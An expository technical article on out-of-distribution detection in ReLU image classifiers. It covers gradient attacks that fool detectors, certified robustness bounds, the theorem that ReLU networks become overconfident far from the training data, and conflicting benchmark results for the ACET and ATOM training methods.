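# Provable adversarial robustness of out-of-distribution detectors built on ReLU networks

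## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and how an attacker defeats the detector

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed number of classes, so a digit classifier labels even a photograph of a dog as one of the ten digits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that fall outside the classifier's task, so that a person can take over or the system can fall back to a safe state. Inputs of the kind represented in the training data are called in-distribution. A detector that works well on ordinary OOD inputs may still fail when an attacker alters them by amounts too small to see. Provable adversarial robustness is a mathematical guarantee against such failures, given as a computed upper bound on the detector's output that holds for every permitted alteration. The research mainly concerns image classifiers built as ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose hidden units output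 max(0, t) for an incoming value t.

### From logits to a detection score

A network with K classes ends in K real numbers, the logits f_1(x), ..., f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))]

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the confidence is 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, and multiplying the original logits by five raises it to 0.99, without changing the order of the classes. If the logits are equal, all three probabilities are 1/3, which is the lowest possible confidence for three classes. For K classes, the lowest is 1/K.

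The simplest detector accepts an input when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold and rejects it otherwise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this idea on images, text and speech. It also showed that confidence can be a poor estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. A classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise. Confidence is still useful for ranking inputs, because real digits mostly receive even higher values. A correctly classified digit outranked a noise image about 90% of the time. A number used to rank inputs in this way is called a detection score, and it can be any number computed from the input.

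The obvious improvement is to train the network to be unsure about things outside its task. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, does this with a second set of images, the training outliers. The training loss has two parts:

average of −log p_y(x) over labelled training data + λ · average of H(p(z)) over training outliers

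Here y is the correct class of x, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5 in their image experiments. H(p) = −(1/K) · [log p_1 + ... + log p_K] is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and it is smallest when all classes are equally likely. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above, H is 1.41, and the minimum for three classes is log 3 = 1.10, so training pushes the three probabilities closer together.

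For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR pictures from it. The chance that the detector ranks a random pair of inputs correctly rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, averaged over kinds of OOD image not used in training. Training a classifier of house numbers with natural photographs as outliers even made it better at flagging emojis. The choice of outliers matters, though. When the researchers used images distorted with noise, the network learned the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

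### Maximising the score

Outlier exposure lowers a network's confidence on the outliers themselves, but nothing in the loss controls its confidence on inputs right beside them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates this gap with a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained with outlier exposure gave the photograph low confidence. A search among images in which every pixel value was within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) found one to which the same network gave high confidence.

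The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In this literature it is usually an l-infinity ball of radius ε around an OOD input z, cut off at the limits of valid pixel values:

B(z, ε) = all images z' with pixel values in [0, 1] such that |z'_i − z_i| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker wants the z' in this ball with the highest detection score h(z'). A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the ball has up to 2^3072 corners, too many to try. Attackers therefore use the gradient to search for a high score, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name is used here to increase the score. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to raise the score. It moves every value a small fixed step in that direction, then projects any value outside the ball back to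 the nearest permitted one. With ε = 0.01 and a step of 0.004, a pixel value that is 0.500 in both the original image and the starting point would reach 0.512 after three upward steps, and the projection would return it to 0.510. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring image found.

Such attacks can completely defeat an undefended detector. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with outlier exposure, on photographs of house numbers. The classifier correctly ranked 97.3% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one house-number photograph when the images were untouched, and 0.0% after an attack with ε = 0.01.

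However, gradients are less reliable around OOD inputs than around familiar ones. If a network has learned to give constant low confidence on outliers, every unit in some layer may receive a negative value and output zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore restarted the attack from several points and also tried images that had fooled other networks. Meinke and colleagues added starting points with reduced contrast or a little noise, as well as an attack that needs no gradients. Without such measures, some detectors looked far more robust than they were. An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the search was poor, and this ambiguity is the main practical reason to want a proof.

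### Two neighbouring attacks

An ordinary adversarial example starts from a familiar input, such as a photograph of a cat, and changes it until the classifier returns the wrong class. An attack on a detector starts from an input that has no right class and changes it until the detection score is high for any class. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* that the attacker follows the gradient of the detection score rather than that of the classification loss. Testing a detector with attacks designed for the classifier overstates the detector's robustness. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier defences that had been evaluated this way.

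An attacker can also lower the score of a familiar input until the detector rejects it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both attacks with a driving example. In the outlier attack, a slightly altered mailbox passes the detector and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the inlier attack, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign and the car does not stop. Both attacks work on standard networks. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports attacks on softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, about 0.03. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell to 27.89% when the in-distribution images were altered and to 3.76% when the OOD images were altered.

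Researchers disagree about whether a detector should resist both attacks. Chen and colleagues hold that a small perturbation changes neither what an image shows nor which distribution it belongs to. Meinke and colleagues accept this for OOD inputs, since an invisible change should not make a mailbox pass for a stop sign. But they argue that a familiar image with a highly unusual perturbation may reasonably count as OOD, and that robustness around familiar images is known to reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues seem to have the better case when a false rejection is itself dangerous, as it is with a stop sign. When rejection only refers the input to a human, the outlier attack is the main threat, and the certificates of Bitterwolf, Meinke and their co-authors address only that attack.

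### What the measures mean

The standard measure of a detector is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input x gets a higher score than a random OOD input z. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100% and a random one 50%. The worst-case AUC lets the attacker choose the best point in the ball around each OOD input:

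worst-case AUC = probability that h(x) > max h(z') over all z' in B(z, ε)

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a realistic network, but attacks bound it from below and certificates bound it from above. An attack finds an image in the ball, and the score of that image can't exceed the maximum. The AUC computed from these scores is called the adversarial AUC. A certificate is a computed upper bound on the score of every image in the ball. One way to compute it is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The AUC computed from certificates is called the guaranteed AUC.

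Five invented images show how the enclosure works. Two are in-distribution, with confidences 0.95 and 0.70. The other three are OOD:

| | Untouched | Found by attack | True maximum | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OOD image B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| OOD image C | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
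| AUC | 100% | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Pairing each in-distribution image with each OOD image gives six pairs. In the attack column, both in-distribution images outrank A, only the one at 0.95 outranks B, and neither outranks C, so three of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 50%. In practice the true maxima are unknown, and we know only that the worst-case AUC lies between the guaranteed 17% and the adversarial 50%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a tighter certificate can raise the lower bound. For an ordinary network with no useful certificate, the guaranteed AUC is 0.

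A worst-case AUC of 33% means that in a third of the pairs, the familiar image keeps the higher confidence whatever the attacker does within the ball. On untouched data, 33% would be worse than chance, and one could reverse the score to obtain 67%. Reversing the score does not help under attack, because the attacker would reverse the search as well. A worst-case AUC of 50% is not a meaningful pass mark by itself, because a useless detector that gives every input the same confidence cannot be attacked and scores 50% under the usual convention that a tie counts as half a correct pair. (Bitterwolf and colleagues also define a conservative AUC that gives ties no credit, under which this detector gets 0.) A guaranteed AUC is therefore informative only alongside the AUC on untouched inputs.

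A working system also needs a threshold, whereas the AUC averages over all thresholds. The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst case and a certificate gives an upper bound, the reverse of AUC. This test is much harsher than AUC. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 lets through both familiar images, but also all three OOD images at their true maxima, so the false positive rate is 100% even though the worst-case AUC is 33%. When Meinke and colleagues attacked a network trained with outlier exposure, its false positive rate on house numbers rose from 15.4% to 100%. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their improvement on CIFAR-10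 from 34.9% to 9.5% is in the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

### A guarantee in a ball and a guarantee in the limit

A certificate covers one ball around one input. A second kind of guarantee concerns behavior infinitely far from the training data. It establishes the limit of the confidence at βx as an input x is scaled by an ever larger number β. Ideally, this limit is 1/K, where K is the number of classes. For standard ReLU networks it is generally 1, because they consist of finitely many affine pieces, some of which extend to infinity.

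Neither guarantee implies the other, as two classifiers on the number line show. Each has two classes, so its confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a gap of 10 gives more than 0.9999. The first classifier has a gap of 0 from −10 to 10 and a gap that grows steadily outside that range. The ball of radius 1 around the input 5 has a perfect certificate because confidence is 0.5 throughout it, yet confidence tends to 1 far away in both directions. The second classifier has a gap that rises to a peak of 10 at the input 5 and is 0 below −5 and above 15. Its limit is perfect because confidence is 0.5 far away in both directions, but the ball around 5 contains a point where confidence exceeds 0.9999.

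Real networks can also have one guarantee without the other. CCU, a method that adds density models to a classifier, has a proof that confidence becomes uniform far from the data. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues used an attack with ε = 0.01 on a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC against house numbers fell from 97.1% to 14.8%. Their own method, GOOD, has certificates within the ball but no proof about confidence far from the data. Meinke and colleagues followed GOOD's confidence outward from OOD images in random directions. It stayed low in every direction they tested, but it could still climb to 1 in another.

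The two guarantees also cover different inputs. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so multiplying an image by a large β soon produces an invalid image, and a proof about the limit may not give the distance at which confidence becomes low. The certificate applies to real images at a stated radius, but only to those for which someone has computed it.

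## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data

ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data because of their architecture, and training does not remove this overconfidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the network's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number. The theorem requires only one weak condition on the weights, and its proof uses little more than the geometry of convex sets.

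### Affine pieces

An affine function has the form Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. Call a hidden unit of a ReLU network on when the weighted sum that it receives, plus its offset, is positive, and off otherwise. Among inputs with the same pattern of on and off units, the ReLU function simply multiplies each unit's value by 1 or 0. Writing these multipliers as a diagonal matrix Σ, the logits of a network with one hidden layer are

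f(x) = W_2 Σ (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 Σ W_1) x + (W_2 Σ b_1 + b_2)

This is affine, with V = W_2 Σ W_1 and a = W_2 Σ b_1 + b_2. More layers add factors to the product, but the result is still affine.

The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Given the pattern of the earlier layers, a unit is on when x satisfies a linear inequality. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. This makes it convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

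*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line. The three lines cut the plane into seven regions, a triangle in the middle and six regions around it that extend to infinity. The second-layer unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses a line, and in this example it forms a closed ring around the triangle. The ring splits each of the six outer regions in two, making thirteen regions in total, of which only the six outside the ring are unbounded. In larger networks the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network and the number of inputs, but the network's behavior as an input moves toward infinity depends only on the unbounded regions.

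### From one region to certainty

For an input x, the points βx with β ≥ 0 form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray meets it in one unbroken stretch and cannot return after leaving. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only finitely many times, and beyond some value of β it stays in a single region.

In that last region the network is affine, so the logit of class k is

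f_k(βx) = β s_k + a_k, where s_k = ⟨v_k, x⟩

and v_k is the k-th row of V. The number s_k is the rate at which the logit changes along the ray. Let m be the class with the largest rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_m) gives

p_m(βx) = 1 / [1 + sum over l ≠ m of exp(−β(s_m − s_l) − (a_m − a_l))]

Each difference s_m − s_l is positive, so each exponential tends to 0 and the probability tends to 1. The offsets can only delay this. With ten classes, confidence reaches 99.9% once the largest logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1.

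The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest rate. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If rows v_k and v_l differ, their classes have equal rates only on the hyperplane ⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ = 0, which has zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost any x rather than for every x. The researchers find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition unless its output is constant. The condition is stronger than the proof needs, because ties below the largest rate don't affect the result.

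### A one-dimensional example

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit relu(x) = max(0, x) and two logits:

f_1(x) = 2·relu(x) − 1 and f_2(x) = relu(x)

It has two linear regions, which meet at x = 0.

| x | f_1 | f_2 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 0.9999 |

For positive x, the rows of V are 2 and 1, so the first logit grows by one more than the second for every unit of x. They are equal at x = 1, and confidence then rises towards 1 as x grows. For negative x, the hidden unit outputs 0 and both rows of V are 0, so the logits stay at −1 and 0 and confidence stays at 0.73, however large |x| becomes. The condition excludes this case. Even here, confidence stays above the ideal 0.5 because the offsets differ.

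Such flat regions may be less unusual than Hein and colleagues suggest when a network has trained on outliers. That training can switch off every unit in a layer around an outlier, which makes V the zero matrix and also stalls gradient attacks. The theorem does not apply along a ray that ends in such a region, but someone would have to show that the region extends to infinity, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce this in training.

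### Why changes to the output do not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, usually to make a classifier's probabilities more accurate. The rates become s_k/T and their differences remain positive, so confidence still tends to 1. With T = 10 in the example above, confidence at x = 10 drops from 0.9999 to 0.71, but confidence at x = 91 is 0.9999. A reject option based on a confidence threshold also fails, because confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 far enough from the training data.

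Adding a "none of these" class is not enough either. Its logit adds a row to V, and that logit may have the largest rate in some directions but not in others. Training for low confidence on outliers does not help either, because the theorem covers every set of weights that meets its condition. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with outlier exposure on a synthetic two-class problem, where confidence falls just outside the data but rises again further away.

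Their remedy, PreLoad, adds a class whose logit grows faster than the others. Let G(x) be the values in the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are affine in G(x), while the extra logit is w·G(x)² + b, where each value is squared separately and every weight in w is positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to β, while the extra one grows with β². In the one-dimensional example, an extra logit of 0.1·relu(x)² is 10 at x = 10, below the first class's 19, but 90 at x = 30, above the first class's 59. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra logit eventually becomes the largest for almost any input, under a condition on identical rows like the one above. For negative x in the example, the hidden unit is off, so the extra logit stays at 0.

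### Radial basis functions

Overconfidence far away is not a property of all classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network has logits of the form

f_k(x) = sum over l of α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_1, ..., x_N are the training inputs, the α_kl are learned weights and γ > 0 sets the width of the bumps. Each term is a bump centred on one training input. Far from all of them every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability near 1/K.

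Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes j and k, of the sum of |α_jl − α_kl| over l. No bump at x is higher than exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most A·exp(−γr²). If

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then this difference is at most log(1 + Kε), and every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep confidence at or below 0.11. The ReLU theorem has no such distance in it, since the point at which a ray enters its last region depends on all the weights. The RBF bound also measures distance from the training data, whereas the ReLU theorem scales inputs away from the origin.

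The researchers called getting a comparable result for neural networks a very important open problem. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, later gave one answer that keeps the ReLU layers and changes what follows them. It includes a proof for NatPN, an uncertainty method that fits a probability density to the outputs of a ReLU network. The proof starts from the same lemma about rays, but shows that NatPN becomes uncertain far along a ray, where a softmax becomes certain. In the last region, the network's output moves along a straight half-line to infinity, where the density tends to zero, and so does the evidence that the model assigns to its prediction. The proof requires the rows of V to be linearly independent and the density to have bounded derivatives.

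### Images lie in a bounded box

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but valid pixel values are bounded. Scaling up an image soon takes it outside the valid range, possibly long before it reaches the last linear region along its ray. Within that range, the logits are bounded and the maximum confidence is below 1, though it can be extremely close to 1.

Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor by which images of uniform random noise must be scaled for a normally trained network's confidence to reach 99.9%. Most of the scaled images were invalid because they contained values above 1, so the researchers also clipped those values to 1 and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence.

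| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

ACET, a training method from the same paper, raised the median factor to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, but the networks still became highly confident far enough out. The right-hand column is more worrying in practice because those images are valid. However, the networks' high confidence on them is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem. At a factor of 8.1, projection sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to exactly 1, so the image is almost white and no longer lies on the original ray.

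Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the theorem has misled people about how detection fails. Scaling is the obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional plot, but images, text and audio have bounded ranges, so inputs outside them are trivial to detect. They also question whether a digit with magnified pixel intensity should count as OOD at all. For unfamiliar images within the normal range, they find that values in the last hidden layer tend to be smaller than for familiar ones, because the features the network has learned to detect are missing. Smaller values bring the logits closer together and lower confidence.

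To measure the causes of failure, they trained a network on each of five image sets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax-based scores had an average AUC of 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the last hidden layer had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to OOD inputs that land in regions of high softmax confidence. They attribute the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect AUC to OOD and familiar inputs with the same features, which no score computed from that layer can separate. The results varied considerably between image sets. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, high softmax confidence accounted for 9.7 points and shared features for 1.5.

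In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on eight datasets of images and text. As rotation, noise or a change of style made inputs less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with K equally common classes, that guess is a probability of 1/K for each class. The size of the internal features also shrank. These results are compatible with the theorem, because rotating a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch does not multiply its pixel values by a large number.

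So the limit is a poor guide to what a network will do on ordinary, unfamiliar photographs. This conclusion does not extend to adversarial inputs, which Kang and colleagues name as an exception to their pattern and Pearce and colleagues exclude from their study. Some data also has no natural bounds. In hospital records, a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error can produce a value many times too large. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) imitates such errors by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10 or 1,000. Scaling a single feature follows one particular direction, which may be among the exceptions that "almost any x" permits, so this case needs its own argument. A range check would catch many of these errors, but it would miss strange inputs whose values are all in range.

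### Other activations and normalisation

The theorem covers more than plain stacks of ReLU layers. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear operations, and leaky ReLU and max pooling are piecewise affine, so networks built from them are also piecewise affine. Batch normalisation is affine at test time because the statistics it uses to rescale each unit are fixed after training. It keeps the logits bounded on the training set, but Rashid and colleagues point out that it does not bound them on inputs arbitrarily far away.

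Many current networks instead use smooth activations such as the GELU, which is common in transformers. The GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A GELU network has no affine regions, so the proof does not apply as it stands. However, the GELU quickly approaches the ReLU as |x| grows. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) shows that the GELU differs from x by at most 2·exp(−A²/4) when x ≥ A, and from 0 by at most the same amount when x ≤ −A. For A = 6, this bound is about 0.0002.

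Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against inferring a network's behavior from a single unit. They trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and it grew roughly linearly on both sides, with outputs of about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. A single GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, but this network had both units with positive input weights, which grow to the right, and units with negative ones, which grow to the left. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 grew in both directions. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the left side levelled off, much as in the one-dimensional example above.

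These were regression networks, but the conclusion also holds for classifiers without normalisation layers. Along a ray, the input to each first-layer unit rises linearly with β, falls linearly with β or stays constant. In the first two cases the GELU's output approaches the ReLU's, and in the third it is some other constant. Each unit in the next layer therefore also receives a multiple of β plus a constant, up to a vanishing error, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The logits thus have the same rates s_k as in a ReLU network with the same weights. If one rate is larger than all the others, confidence tends to 1.

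Sigmoid and tanh units level off in both directions, so the logits of a network built from them stay bounded. Its confidence therefore cannot tend to 1, though it can still settle at a very high value.

Layer normalisation has a similar effect. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's d values and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by learned scales g and adds learned shifts c. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that, for any input, the length of the resulting vector is at most √d times the largest |g_i|, plus the length of c. Rashid and colleagues conclude that networks with layer normalisation cannot become arbitrarily confident. This holds if everything the output layer receives has passed through the normalisation. In a transformer, residual connections carry values around the internal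 normalisation layers, and Naim and colleagues show that those layers alone do not bound the output. Standard transformers also have a final normalisation just before the output layer, which does bound it.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give a broader result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on a regression task. Without layer normalisation, the expected output over random initial weights grows without bound for some training sets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, it is bounded for every training set. This result depends on how gradient descent behaves, since they also show that a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the training data equally well but produce unbounded outputs.

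Bounding the logits also does not guarantee low confidence. With d = 768, all scales equal to 1 and no shifts, the normalised vector can have a length of 27.7. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can be up to 27.7 apart, three times the lead that gives 99.9% confidence with ten classes. As an input moves outward, the confidence of such a network typically settles at a value that depends on the direction, and the architecture does not push that value towards 1/K.

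## Training against attacks on outliers: ACET, ATOM and their successors

The most direct way to defend a detector against altered OOD inputs is to attack it during training. Hein and colleagues proposed such a method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), in the paper that contains their theorem. Because training cannot remove overconfidence far from the data, ACET targets only valid images.

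### The objective

Write c(u) for the network's confidence at an image u. ACET minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over labelled training data + λ · average over training outliers z of [max of log c(u) over all u in B(z, ε)]

With ten classes, log c(u) ranges from −2.30, when all classes are equally likely, to 0. Without the maximum, the second term contains only the confidence at z. Hein and colleagues call this simpler method CEDA, and in practice it differs little from outlier exposure.

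PGD approximates the maximum confidence near each outlier. At each training step, it starts from the outlier and searches for a nearby image with high confidence, and the weight update then lowers the confidence on that image. The updated network has high confidence on other nearby images, which later attacks can find.

In the original experiments the outliers were noise. Hein and colleagues made half of them by shuffling the pixels of training images and drew the other half from uniform noise, then blurred each image and stretched its contrast. Using noise avoids a conflict between the two loss terms. If the ball around an outlier contained a picture of a cat, one term would raise the confidence there and the other would lower it. The radius was 0.3, far larger than in later work on CIFAR-10. The training attack took 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to change a pixel by the full radius, and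 the test attack took 200 steps.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUCs were as follows:

| OOD images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, after attack | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers, untouched | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, untouched | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Training on noise alone gave no protection against adversarially altered noise, while ACET gave almost complete protection without reducing accuracy. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred other classes. Hein and colleagues correctly designed their test attack to target confidence, but the only OOD images they attacked were noise of the kind used in training, not the house numbers or the other photographs.

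Their MNIST result for CEDA also calls for caution. CEDA trains without attacks, yet it kept an AUC of 99.8% on attacked noise. The network may have been robust there, but an attack whose search stalled would have produced the same figure.

### Choosing outliers and attacking both sides

In a collection of millions of photographs, a network already rejects many easily, and training on them improves it little. ATOM, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore selects the outliers to train on. It gives the classifier an extra class for outliers, and a high probability for that class marks an input as OOD. In each round of training, ATOM draws a large random pool of outliers, ranks them by this probability under the current network, and trains on images from the low end of the ranking. For example, if it selects two outliers from four with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20,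 it keeps those with 0.60 and 0.20. Like ACET, ATOM also attacks outliers during training, which finds difficult points near the selected images.

ALOE, from the paper with the altered stop sign, attacks familiar images as well. As Azizmalayeri and colleagues summarise it, its objective is

average over familiar x of [max of −log p_y(x') over x' in B(x, ε)] + λ · average over outliers z of [max of H(p(z')) over z' in B(z, ε)]

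The first term is ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker tries to cause a misclassification. The second term uses the same H as outlier exposure, and the attacker tries to move the prediction away from equal probabilities.

### Conflicting results for ACET

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ACET harder than its inventors had. They replaced the noise with 80 Million Tiny Images and the log confidence with H, and they attacked photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the task, house numbers as OOD data and a radius of 0.01, ACET had an adversarial AUC of 88.0%, compared with 3.7% for outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues later retrained ACET, attacked it at the same radius on the same OOD data, and measured 4.6%. They also retrained ATOM, which reached 24.1%, and tested networks that ATOM's developers had released for both methods.

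| Network | Architecture | Training outliers | Training radius | Accuracy | AUC, untouched | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, Bitterwolf and colleagues | Plain convolutional | Tiny Images | 0.01 | 89.3% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| ACET, retrained by Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% |
| ACET, released network | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 8/255 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 87.6% |
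| ATOM, retrained by Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% |
| ATOM, released network | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 8/255 | 95.2% | 99.6% | 8.6% |

The first two rows differ in architecture, outliers, training code and attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with 500 steps and five restarts, and also tried images that had fooled other networks. Meinke and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the same settings. They also ran a second version of PGD from seven starting points and a search that doesn't use gradients.

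The newer attack's greater strength is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the released ACET network kept 87.6% under it (third row). Meinke and colleagues write that their retraining is not to blame, since the released networks do even worse. On house numbers, this holds for ATOM (8.6% for the released network against 24.1% for the retrained one), but the released ACET network did better than the retrained one.

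The retraining seems to have gone wrong. On unattacked test images from OpenImages, the collection that supplied its training outliers, the retrained ACET network had an AUC of 81.7%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary classifier and 99.7% for outlier exposure. Under attack, ACET's AUC fell to 5.6%. A network that detects new images from its own outlier collection this poorly has learned little from the outliers, so its failure under attack is better evidence of a poor training run than of a flaw in ACET's method.

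The change of outliers is an obvious possible explanation, but the released ACET network for the CIFAR-100 task used both Tiny Images and a DenseNet, and its adversarial AUC on house numbers was still 0.0%. Meinke and colleagues report that training ACET and ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though none of these experiments varies one factor at a time. The robustness of one network does not show that another trained by the same method is robust.

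The results also depend heavily on which OOD images are used. The retrained ACET network had an adversarial AUC of 3.7% on classroom photographs from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, but 91.3% on a resized version of LSUN. For ATOM, the figures were 20.1% and 98.4%. Both methods would have appeared robust in an evaluation that used only the resized images.

ATOM did much better on CIFAR-100. The retrained ATOM network had an adversarial AUC of 67.0% on house numbers and 50.3% on CIFAR-10 images, while ACET had 0.7% and 1.4%. But the retrained ATOM network's classification accuracy was 68.3%, against 77.4% for an ordinary network. The released ATOM network for the same task had an accuracy of 75.1% and an adversarial AUC of 0.2% on house numbers. Even an AUC of 67.0% would be of limited use in a working system, because with the threshold set to let through 95% of familiar images, 97.4% of the attacked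 house numbers passed too. At a radius of 8/255, about three times as large, the AUC fell to 15.2%.

### Searching a flat network

ACET and ATOM train a network so that its output is flat around outliers. PGD stalls in flat regions, so the networks are hard to attack even where they are not robust.

Suppose that a single pixel has a value of 0.300, and an attack can change it by up to 0.01. Confidence is 0.10 for every value up to 0.305 and then rises to 0.90 at 0.310. A gradient attack that starts at 0.300 does not move because the slope there is zero, so it returns a maximum of 0.10. A random start within the allowed range lands on the rising part a quarter of the time, and at least one of five random starts does so 76% of the time. In an image with 3,072 values, random starts can miss such a region much more easily.

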